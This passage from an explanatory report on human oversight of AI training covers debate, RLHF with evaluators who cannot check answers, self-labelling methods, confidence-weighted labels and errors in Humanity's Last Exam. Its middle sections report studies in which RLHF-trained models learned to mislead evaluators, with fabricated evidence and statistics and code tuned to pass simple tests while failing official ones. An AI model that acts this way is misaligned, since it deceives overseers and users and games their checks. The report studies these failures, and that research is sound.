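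However, both experiments made the adviser argue for the wrong answer about half the time. This gives a fair test of whether people can resist bad arguments, but it is unlike the usual situation, in which a model recommends the answer it considers right. The figures that Rahman and colleagues report make it possible to estimate the difference. Their judges ended up right in 84% of the sessions where the adviser was right and 37% of those where it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to an adviser that was right three-quarters of the time, like GPT-4 in the Upwork experiment, their accuracy would be

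0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% = 72%

which is slightly better than the 70% they achieved with debate. And they would do better still, at 75%, by always agreeing with the adviser.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any such method had beaten people who simply consulted a leading model that chose its own side. The experiment by Carro and colleagues came later but isn't such a test, since it also assigned the adviser's side. Debate is more promising when a developer can't trust the model to recommend what it considers true, for example because its training rewarded it for convincing people who couldn't spot its errors.

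## What a model learns from evaluators who cannot spot its errors

A labeler who can't check an answer has to judge it by how it looks. Training on such labels rewards answers that look right, so a model can learn to persuade labelers who miss its errors, even though no one meant to teach it that. The difference between looking right and being right is greatest on subjects the labelers know least about.

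### How a wrong answer can earn more reward

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when Sweden switched to driving on the right. The correct year is 1967, and labelers compare two replies:

- "I think it was 1967, but I'm not certain."
- "Sweden switched on 3 September 1963, known as Dagen H, after years of public debate."

The second reply gets the year wrong but is otherwise true and sounds better informed. Suppose labelers who know the year always choose the first reply, and three-quarters of the others choose the second. If a share *k* of labelers know the year, the second reply wins a share *w* = 0.75 × (1 − *k*) of the comparisons. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly will score the second reply higher than the first by ln(*w* / (1 − *w*)).

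| Labelers who know the year | Comparisons the wrong reply wins | Its lead in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | +1.10 |
| 20% | 60% | +0.41 |
| 50% | 37.5% | −0.51 |
| 90% | 7.5% | −2.51 |

The correct reply scores higher only if more than a third of the labelers know the year. From many such comparisons, a reward model learns that labelers tend to prefer exact dates and a firm tone, and further training makes the language model use both more often.

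Labelers' ignorance does less harm where the model knows the answer. If 20% of labelers know the year and the rest pick at random between two equally confident replies, "1967" beats "1963" in 60% of comparisons, so the labels still slightly favor the truth. It does more harm where the model is also unsure, because dropping "I'm not certain" is much easier than finding the right year. Targeted feedback sends people many such questions, and lay evaluators who can't follow a question tend to defer to the model.

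### An experiment with little time to check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset by picking one of two options and arguing for it. The other wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset, which have an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

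The researchers trained the QuALITY model with two rewards. The task-specific reward came from a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such questions. The general reward came from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For APPS, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they simulated a human check. People in a pilot study had run about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest official tests. This reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

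Real people then judged 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after the training. The 35 QuALITY evaluators were native English speakers from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes per question. The ten APPS evaluators studied computer science or electronic engineering, knew Python and had ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts, and the researchers had already dropped candidates who did badly in a practice round. The QuALITY evaluators had relevant skills but too little time for anyone to read a story of several thousand words properly.

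| | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The researchers summarize the last column as increases of 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, by which they mean percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators approved wrong answers about 60% more often on both tasks.

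After training, the answers were harder to fault. Less effort by evaluators doesn't explain the change, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540). Before training, the QuALITY model's answers sometimes supported both options or included irrelevant, made-up evidence. Afterwards they supported one option and included better made-up evidence, including statistics. The programs became more tangled, so evaluators relied on running tests, but the programs had also become good at passing simple tests. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

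In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for correctness itself. Accuracy rose, and false approvals increased far less than before. The training method was otherwise the same, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

### Missing stories and shortened problems

The QuALITY result is weaker than it looks. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, read the experiment's code and found that the reward models' input did not include the story. The model in training received only the story's opening, about 480 tokens (a few hundred words). Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question.

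A model that can't find the right answer can only guess and argue well for its guess. In a rerun of the original setup, the trained model chose the same option about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

They then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model being trained, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy under the general reward rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it went from about 52% to 50%.

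Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, to the missing text, but their results don't fully support this. When they removed the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the pattern did not return. The newer model or the new instructions must therefore account for part of the difference. They also did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether people would approve more of the corrected model's remaining errors.

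Chandna and colleagues also published a reply from the original team, who say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long text either. That is a fair reason to withhold it from the reward model, which stands in for an uninformed evaluator, but not from the model in training. The worry about human feedback is that a model that could have given the right answer learns to give a convincing one instead, and without the story this model usually couldn't have known the right answer. The team replied that training software commonly shortens inputs, but their paper hadn't mentioned withholding the story from either model.

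The corrected run is better evidence about informed evaluators, because a reward model that can consult the story is like a labeler who can check the answers. Training against it mostly taught the model to answer correctly.

The programming result holds up better. The training setup cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. But only ten people judged the programs. Nine made more mistakes after the model's training, and the average increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

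Later work supports the general mechanism. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) counted four kinds of misleading language in a model's replies before and after RLHF: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true statements that leave a false impression. It reports that after training, over 80% of replies got the evaluators' top rating, a 48% increase, while all four kinds became more common on a benchmark called Marketplace. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for changing a listener's beliefs, and misaligned behavior, including fabrication, increased substantially. Truth played no part in the reward, so this is a harsher test than ordinary human feedback. Misbehavior fell and persuasion improved when the researchers started from a better-prepared model, told it which strategies to use, and made the reward depend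 on how it persuaded.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' ratings. They doubt that the 2024 experiment shows how strong the effect is when paid annotators give the feedback.

### Training a model on its own consistent labels

If labelers reward the wrong things, a developer can try to estimate how reliable each one is and train accordingly, or can stop using their labels. Wen later tested the second option with colleagues at Anthropic in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). They had a pretrained model label a dataset, then trained the model on its own labels. A pretrained model has learned to predict text but has not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers assume that it already has concepts such as "true"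 and "helpful" and only needs prompting to apply them.

Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for labels that fit together. It gives a full set of labels the score

*U* = α × Σ log P(label | example, all the other labels) − number of contradictions

where P is the model's own probability and α is a constant. The first term is high if the model could guess each label from the rest. The second penalizes logical conflicts, such as marking two different answers to one sum as correct. Without it, the method could score well by giving every example the same label.

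The researchers illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, or the reverse, and that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, or the reverse. Exactly one statement in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible labelings. The model assigns the highest probability to the labeling in which honesty and correct code are the more harmless options, so that labeling scores highest.

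Trying every labeling of a large dataset would take too long, so the method searches step by step. It starts with eight examples with random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model scores as most likely given the other labeled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls by an amount *d*, it keeps the change with probability e^(−*d*/*T*), where *T* shrinks as the search goes on. Accepting some of these drops early on lets the search escape from a poor set of labels.

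The researchers compared the results on four tasks: checking solutions to school math problems (GSM8K), separating facts from common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca), and identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Accuracy after learning from | Gold labels | Crowdsourced labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own consistent labels |
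|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Blog authors | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The method scored within about a point of gold labels and 2.5 points above crowdsourced ones. In the Alpaca comparison, the labels it was compared with came from one person per pair, while the test answers came from a majority of four people, so part of the method's advantage may come from avoiding one person's mistakes.

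The blog task is closer to the problem of uninformed labelers. Five experienced readers and writers labeled 48 training pairs and were right on 53.8% of them, barely better than guessing. A model trained on their labels did much worse than one trained on its own labels. When people know less than the model, leaving out their labels can improve the results.

Wen and colleagues also tried the method on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained one reward model on Claude's own labels for 5,000 pairs of replies and another on the high-quality human labels that Anthropic uses for its products, then used each to train an assistant. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and coding. A third reward model scored both assistants, so the result depends on how accurate its scores are.

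### Where the method fails

The method can't find a preference that only the developer has. Wen and colleagues built a set of paired poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to pick the better poem. The model did no better than guessing, because nothing in its general idea of a good poem could reveal that someone likes poems about the sun. The same would apply to a company's house style.

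Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) had trouble reproducing the main results. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, they ran the published code with the original settings on Alpaca. The labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before the method had finished 256 examples. The researchers saw the drop only because they had gold labels to compare with. A developer who used the method for lack of gold labels would not have known when to stop.

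Much simpler methods nearly matched the reported results. Showing the model four examples with random labels raised its accuracy by 10 points on GSM8K and 13 points on TruthfulQA. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so the examples must have helped by showing the model what kind of task it faced. Much of the gain in the original experiments may have come from the same source, because the pretrained models started near chance.

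On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule may have revealed some answers. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the rule specified which answers to a question shared the same label. If the model recognized one of them as obviously false, it could label the rest with no knowledge of them.

With more than ten times as many training examples, accuracy from training on gold labels rose by about 10 points, while the simple methods gained less or nothing. The researchers did not test internal coherence maximization at that size.

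Real tasks may be harder than these benchmarks, because something other than truth may stand out more to the model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests this with datasets built for the purpose. The paper includes a method related to internal coherence maximization that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. It doesn't test internal coherence maximization itself.

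In one test, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. In another, the researchers asked which political statements were factually correct, and almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct label, as about arithmetic.

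This failure resembles the one the method was meant to avoid. A human labeler may approve what sounds right, and a model may label examples by what people tend to believe or whose side they take. The resulting labels can be perfectly consistent.

### Why consistency adds no outside knowledge

The model's own probabilities determine every label, given the questions, the consistency rules and the random choices in the search. The search uses no reference sources or human answers, so it can't determine which of two surgical techniques is safer if the model has never learned this.

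Training a model to be consistent can raise its accuracy by applying what it already knows to more of its answers. A model that is sure of one answer can infer that a conflicting answer is wrong, and one that gives different verdicts when asked in different ways can settle on the verdict that best fits its other answers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why this works, which treats the pretrained model as a starting estimate of what is likely and consistency as a way of choosing the behavior that fits this estimate best. On this account, the full process isn't really unsupervised, because the estimate came from the pretraining text, which contains people's misconceptions as well as their knowledge.

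A misconception can therefore win the search. Take ten statements that all depend on the same false belief. Suppose the model gives each label a probability of 80% when the other nine follow the false belief, but only 60% when the other nine follow the truth. Neither set contains a contradiction, so the first term of *U* decides between them:

false belief: 10 × ln 0.8 = −2.2

truth: 10 × ln 0.6 = −5.1

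The method selects the false belief. With a hundred such statements, the gap would be ten times as wide, so adding unlabeled examples would only make this error harder to reverse.

Human labels can correct an error like this if the labelers know better, as they apparently did in one case Wen and colleagues found. On two difficult test sets, one of chat replies and one of mathematics, most of their reward models scored near chance, but the one trained from Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 of Anthropic's human labels scored 66%. Weaker models didn't show this advantage, and with Claude 3.5 Haiku the version trained on the model's own labels was slightly better on average. An earlier version of the study used only Haiku-class models for its reward model and assistant, and Anthropic reported that both beat their human-supervised counterparts. The later comparison suggests that good human labels helped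 the stronger model more, perhaps because it was better able to learn from them.

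## Weighting labels by confidence when the confident are wrong

Leaving out human labels also discards the answers of any labelers who know better than the model. A developer can instead collect several labels for each example and give more weight to the people most likely to be right. The easiest way to find those people is to ask everyone how confident they are, but weighting by confidence improves the labels on some questions and makes them worse on others.

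### The log-odds rule

Suppose several labelers answer a two-way question independently, and each has a known probability *p* of being right. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, each vote multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by *p*/(1 − *p*). Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the best rule gives each vote the weight

*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

and picks the answer with the larger total. A labeler who guesses has *p* = 0.5 and gets no weight. One who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20.

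A single labeler at 0.9 therefore outweighs three at 0.6, whose weights add up to 1.22. If the three pick answer B and the single labeler picks A, a majority vote chooses B, but the weighted vote gives A odds of e^(2.20 − 1.22), or about 2.7 to 1, which makes A 73% likely.

The rule requires each labeler's real accuracy, but the developer usually has only their stated confidence. Suppose the question involves a common misconception, and the labeler who reports 90% confidence is right on such questions only 30% of the time. The correct weight is then ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. The negative weight means this labeler's choice of A is evidence for B, and it makes A only 11% likely. A developer who instead uses 2.20, the weight implied by 90%, will follow the confident labeler on every question of this kind and be right 30% of the time. The majority of the other three labelers would be right 65% of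 the time.

Adding labelers who share a misconception makes the wrong label look more certain. Three people who each report 90% confidence have a combined weight of 6.59, or odds of 729 to 1, even if all three are repeating the same thing they read.

Weighting labels by confidence can fail even when labelers are well calibrated. Suppose a labeler gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, 90 on ordinary questions and ten on misconceptions. If 87 of the ordinary answers and three of the answers on misconceptions are right, the labeler is perfectly calibrated. But if targeted feedback sends this labeler mainly the misconceptions instead of a random sample, most of the answers will be wrong, and the labeler will still report 90% confidence.

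### Neuroscientists working with Llama 2

Confidence weighting worked well in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024), an experiment on predicting the results of neuroscience studies. Each of 100 test cases paired a published abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a version in which GPT-4 had changed the findings, for instance by turning a decrease into an increase. The researchers recruited 171 neuroscience experts, who judged three cases each and marked their confidence on a slider, leaving 503 judgments after exclusions.

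The experts' partners were three sizes of Llama 2, a family of language models from 2023. Each model chose the version with the lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, and the difference in perplexity was the measure of its confidence. The models were more accurate than the experts.

The researchers combined the answers with logistic regression. For one person and one model, the log-odds that the first version is the real one are

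β₀ + β_H × *x*_H + β_M × *x*_M

Here *x*_H is the person's confidence, positive if they chose the first version and negative if they chose the second, and *x*_M is the same for the model. The β values are fitted to cases with known answers. This is the log-odds rule, except that the data determine how much a point of confidence counts. To test the method, the researchers left out one case at a time, fitted the β values on the other 99 and predicted the missing one.

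Adding a human improved all seven teams that the three models can form. The experts were right 63.2% of the time when their confidence was low, 66.5% when it was moderate and 81.9% when it was high. By the log-odds rule, a highly confident expert should get almost three times the weight of an unsure one (1.51 against 0.54). When the researchers ignored confidence and counted only the choices, adding a person no longer reliably helped.

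The reported p-value, below 0.0001, overstates the certainty of the improvement because the test treats the teams as independent, although they all share the same 100 cases and the same human judgments. The setting was also favorable, since the humans were specialists and Yáñez and colleagues deliberately avoided the best models and the cases where models most outperformed humans, because a person can add little to a far better model.

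The researchers also tested the method on distorted photographs of everyday things. When the distortion was strong, most of the image classifiers beat people, yet adding a person again improved every team. Confidence made no difference to the human–machine teams in this test, so the gain came from people and machines making different mistakes. The classifiers, such as AlexNet, were older than Llama 2, so the result doesn't show whether the method would work with a current model. Shi and colleagues found almost no gain from combining newer language models with people, but they used lay raters. Neither test paired a specialist with a current model.

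Asking for confidence can also reduce the number of labelers a developer needs. Someone who is 51% sure that a picture shows a truck normally gives the same label as someone who is certain. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked 248 people for probabilities instead. Each person named the most likely category for a small, blurry image, could add a second, and ruled out the impossible ones. Image classifiers trained on about six such answers per image performed about as well as classifiers trained on 51 ordinary labels per image, though each answer took considerably longer to give, which offsets part of the saving. The method may also miss misconceptions, because a blurry picture gives people a reason to doubt their answers, but someone with a misconception may feel no doubt.

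### When the less confident person is right

*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) reports experiments on what happens when people hold misconceptions. Students in Haifa answered two-choice questions alone and rated their confidence. Koriat then paired students of similar accuracy on paper, without having them meet, and took the more confident member's answer to each question.

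On ordinary questions, taking the more confident person's answer did better than the pair's better member did alone. It failed on questions that most people got wrong, many of which Koriat had included on purpose.

| Percentage right | Better member of the pair | More confident answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which European country is larger | 78.4% | 81.4% |
| General knowledge, most people right | 80.6% | 85.6% |
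| General knowledge, most people wrong | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| Comparing lines and shapes, most people right | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| Comparing lines and shapes, most people wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% |

The loss on general knowledge could be chance, since there were only 13 such questions, but the loss on lines and shapes is unlikely to be. The confidence ratings on the 13 general-knowledge questions are also consistent with a loss. Koriat reports in a supplement that people who answered them wrongly were 70.6% confident on average, while people who answered correctly were 65.9% confident. The log-odds rule would give a typical wrong answer to these questions about a third more weight than a typical right one, and wrong answers already outnumbered right ones by more than three to one.

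According to Koriat, people judge a question by recalling a few relevant facts and impressions, and feel confident when these all point the same way. Because people in one society share most of this material, confidence reflects how popular an answer is, whether or not it is true. When two people disagree, the more confident one is probably right if the question is whether Norway's capital is Oslo or Copenhagen, but probably wrong if it is whether Australia's is Canberra or Sydney. Hertwig (2012), in a commentary on the study, calls these "kind" and "wicked" environments.

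Choosing the less confident answer would have helped on the lines and shapes that most people misjudged, raising accuracy to 31.9%. But a developer without the answers can't tell which questions those are, so one policy has to cover them all. In Koriat's figures for lines and shapes, following confidence gained 3.4 points where most people were right and lost 6.7 where most were wrong, so it lowers overall accuracy once most people are wrong on more than about a third of the questions. For general knowledge, that threshold is a little over half. A random set of questions is unlikely to contain so many misconceptions, but a set chosen for the model's low confidence might, if the model is unsure because its training text repeats the misconception alongside the truth.

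### Picking the answer that beats expectations

Prelec, Seung and McCoy's paper on the Philadelphia misconception also proposes a remedy. Each person answers the question and predicts what share of the others will say yes. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that gets more votes than people predicted, even if it loses the vote.

To show why votes and confidence aren't enough, Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions for imaginary people who reason perfectly from limited evidence. One is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (no), and the other is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (yes).

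| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidences, so any rule that uses only these must give both the same answer and get one wrong. A majority vote gives yes for both. The log-odds rule gives no for both, because for every two people who say yes, with a combined weight of 1.39, one person says no with a weight of 1.61.

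Comparing the actual vote with people's predictions of it distinguishes the two questions. In this example, everyone knows that 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 67% if it weren't, but they don't know whether it is. Their predictions of the yes vote therefore fall between 67% and 95%. The actual yes vote is 67%, lower than predicted, so "no" is surprisingly popular. For Columbia, 67% would say yes if the statement were true and 17% if it were false. The predictions fall between those figures, and the actual yes vote of 67% is higher than predicted, so "yes" is surprisingly popular.

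Real people don't reason so neatly, but the method still made 21% fewer errors than majority voting over 490 questions about state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and art prices. On the 290 questions where the researchers also asked people how confident they were, it made 24% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

Errors fell by 48% on questions about state capitals, which students at two leading American universities answered, but by only 14% on trivia. The trivia answers came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who are the group most like lay raters. On 81% of the trivia questions, their average prediction was close to an even split, so the method had little basis for overruling the majority.

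The method can correct a misconception only if some people know the truth and the correct answer gets more votes than the group predicts. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania usually expect most others to say Philadelphia, and people who say Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree, so Harrisburg can get more votes than predicted. If nobody knows the truth, the method can't recover it from the votes. The lay raters who answered graduate-level science questions may often have been in that position.

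Small panels are a further obstacle. If one person in five knows the answer, a panel of three has a 49% chance of including anyone who does, compared with 89% for a panel of ten. Most studies in which lay raters corrected an AI used between three and six answers per question. A developer would have to pay for more people and ask each of them a second question, and could instead spend that money on someone who knows the subject.

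### Adjusting the preference model for unreliable labelers

A developer can estimate what labelers know, rather than ask how sure they are, and build the estimate into the reward model. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every labeler the same probability σ(Δ) of preferring the first of two replies, where Δ is the first reply's score minus the second's. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 machine-learning workshop paper, proposes adjusting this formula for how well a labeler's feedback is likely to match what they truly value. In a test where labelers were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

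Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, describe two ways of making an adjustment of this kind. One gives each labeler a probability *q* of reporting the label that fits the scores:

P = *q* × σ(Δ) + (1 − *q*) × σ(−Δ)

The other multiplies the difference in scores by a trust value α:

P = σ(α × Δ)

When *q* = 0.5 or α = 0, the labeler's choice is random and has no effect on the scores. When *q* < 0.5 or α < 0, the labeler tends to choose the worse reply, so the model learns the opposite of what they chose.

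The formulas imply different things about obvious cases. At a large difference of Δ = 6, an ordinary labeler would choose the better reply 99.8% of the time, a labeler with α = 0.5 would do so 95% of the time, and one with *q* = 0.6 only 60% of the time. The trust value suits people who are careless or slightly unsure, since they mostly make mistakes on close comparisons. The error probability describes ignorance better, because a person who can't see a factual mistake will miss it however serious it is.

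Bad labels can be useful with the right *q*. In the earlier example about Sweden's switch to driving on the right, labelers chose the correct reply only 40% of the time when one in five knew the year. A model with *q* = 0.4 would treat those votes as strong evidence for the correct reply. But the developer would have to know the year to know that *q* was 0.4 on this question.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, try to learn people's expertise from the labels. They replace α with a function *s*(*x*) of the labeler's background *x*, and alternate between small updates to this function and to the rewards, holding one fixed while they update the other. A negative *s*(*x*) means that people with that background tend to prefer the worse reply.

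Labels alone can't separate expertise from reward, because doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring part of the expertise score *s*(*x*) to be known in advance. In their language-model setting, *x* covers traits like age and gender and does not depend on the question, so a nurse would get the same score on contract law as on medicine. Targeted feedback needs an estimate of what a person knows about the particular question the model found hard.

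### Estimating reliability without gold labels

*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) lists three ways to estimate how reliable labelers are: agreement with other labelers, a statistical procedure called expectation maximization, and comparison with gold labels. Only gold labels add information from outside the group of labelers.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses expectation maximization to decide which preference labels a language model should learn from. The algorithm alternates between estimating the true answers from the labels, giving more weight to reliable people, and re-estimating each person's reliability from how often their labels match those estimates. Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, and the process settles on a stable solution, though not necessarily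 the best one. The "true" preference is whichever one best explains the labels, and no step checks it against the world.

This works if people's mistakes are scattered. An invented case with ten labelers and 100 questions shows the effect of a shared misconception. Each labeler gets 81 of the 90 ordinary questions right, and their errors are scattered enough that the majority is always right. The other ten questions involve a misconception that seven of the labelers hold.

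| | Ordinary questions right | Misconception questions right | Real accuracy | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three informed labelers | 81 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 91% | 81% |
| Seven others | 81 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 81% | 91% |

Judging labelers by agreement rates the informed ones as less reliable than the others. The log-odds rule would then give each informed labeler a weight of 1.45 and each of the others 2.31. On the misconception questions, the majority's advantage would grow from 7:3 to almost 4:1, so the reweighted labels would be no more accurate than a simple vote but would look more certain.

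Learned trust values have the same weakness, but more severely. Hosseini and colleagues point out that reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. The labels therefore fit equally well whether most people are right and a few are consistently wrong, or the reverse. Their method starts with all rewards at zero and equal trust in everyone, so the larger group sets the initial direction. They say that it needs a reliable majority. In their synthetic tests, it found the correct direction in about 99% of the cases that met this condition. If most labelers shared a misconception on most of the questions, the method would learn the misconception and then reverse the labels of those who knew better.

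Other methods use the same assumption as a starting estimate. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), which compares how well AI models understand emotions, first assumes that a labeler is about 83% reliable, then adjusts that estimate based on the labels. This keeps a few odd answers from ruining a labeler's score. Its documentation describes the result as the model's own estimate, not an independent measure of accuracy. On a low-confidence slice, where lay raters are sometimes right less than half the time, a starting value of 83% would be far too high.

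Using AI labelers doesn't avoid the problem. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate the reliability of AI judges along with the quality of the models those judges compare. They warn that if the method for combining judgments is based on wrong assumptions, more data can increase confidence in a wrong result.

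*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a different approach, which is to interpret feedback in light of what the evaluator believes the AI did. Suppose an evaluator runs two simple tests on a program, believes that it works, and approves it. A developer who knew which tests the evaluator had run could treat the approval as good evidence that the evaluator wants working programs, but poor evidence that this one works. This helps when the developer can observe what evaluators saw, but it is harder to apply to misconceptions that evaluators already had.

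Developers often mix in gold questions, whose answers are already known, to check on their labelers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies how to use these questions to motivate labelers, whom it places on a scale from labeling at random to full commitment. This scale measures effort, and a fully committed labeler can still believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Gold questions also tend to be easy, since easy questions are the cheapest to get answers for, so a labeler who scores 90% on them may score 30% on the examples that are hard for the model.

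A useful check would use questions from the low-confidence slice itself, with answers from paid specialists. Fifty questions would be enough to tell good labelers from bad ones on the slice as a whole. Someone who is right 30% of the time would get about 15 right, give or take three, while someone right 60% of the time would get about 30. But an average over the slice can hide a misconception about one subject, so a developer who wants to weight labels by subject would need specialist answers in each subject.

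## Humanity's Last Exam, where expert answers were often wrong

Specialists can check lay raters' work only if their own answers are right. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions for testing AI models, and the lay raters in the nine-dataset study got only about one in eight right. Experts wrote both the questions and the official answers, yet audits found fault with 15% to 29% of the answers checked, probably partly because the organizers kept only questions that models failed. Targeted feedback can collect wrong labels in the same way.

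### How the organizers chose the questions

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, created the exam because leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests such as MMLU. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the process. Nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, wrote questions on more than a hundred subjects, from hummingbird anatomy to Biblical Hebrew. Each question needed a short, unambiguous answer and a written explanation. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each, and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

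Authors had to try their questions on AI models before submitting them. Every question went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and questions without images also went to two other versions of o1. On questions that called for a written answer, all the models had to be wrong. On multiple-choice questions, one model could be right, since it might have guessed. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the author's. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions met the requirement.

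Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews, mainly to help its author improve it. The organizers and a group of expert reviewers chose the final set. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the organizers, reviewers were to spend three to five minutes on a question and did not have to check the whole explanation if that would take more than five. Few people can solve a graduate-level problem in that time, so the official answer often depended on the question's author alone. The models' failure on a question could not confirm the official answer, because models also fail questions whose official answers are wrong.

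### Why selecting what models fail concentrates errors

Suppose authors submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them have the wrong official answer. If models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, 760 drop out and 190 remain. Suppose the other 50 all stay in, since a model that gives the right answer to one of them is marked wrong. The exam then has 240 questions, and 50 of them, or about 21%, have wrong answers.

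If a share *e* of submitted questions have wrong answers and models solve a share *s* of the sound ones, then

share of wrong answers in the exam = *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*))

With *e* at 5%, the result depends heavily on how good the models are:

| Sound questions that models solve | Questions left from 1,000 | Share with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
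| 80% | 240 | 21% |
| 90% | 145 | 34% |
| 95% | 98 | 51% |

Better models remove more of the sound questions but none of the faulty ones. A starting error rate of 5% is realistic. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a language model built mainly for Arabic, cites estimated error rates of at least 3.3% across ten standard test sets and 6.5% for MMLU.

The exam's own numbers are close to the example. Models stopped about 81% of the 70,000 attempts. If just 3% of the attempts had wrong answers and all of these got through, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 survivors, or 16%. (This is a rough calculation, because authors could change a question and try it again, and reviewers probably caught some of the errors.)

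Selection removes some faulty questions, because a model that shares the question writer's misconception gives the official answer, and the question drops out. The questions that remain are those where the models disagree with the writer, including those where the models are right.

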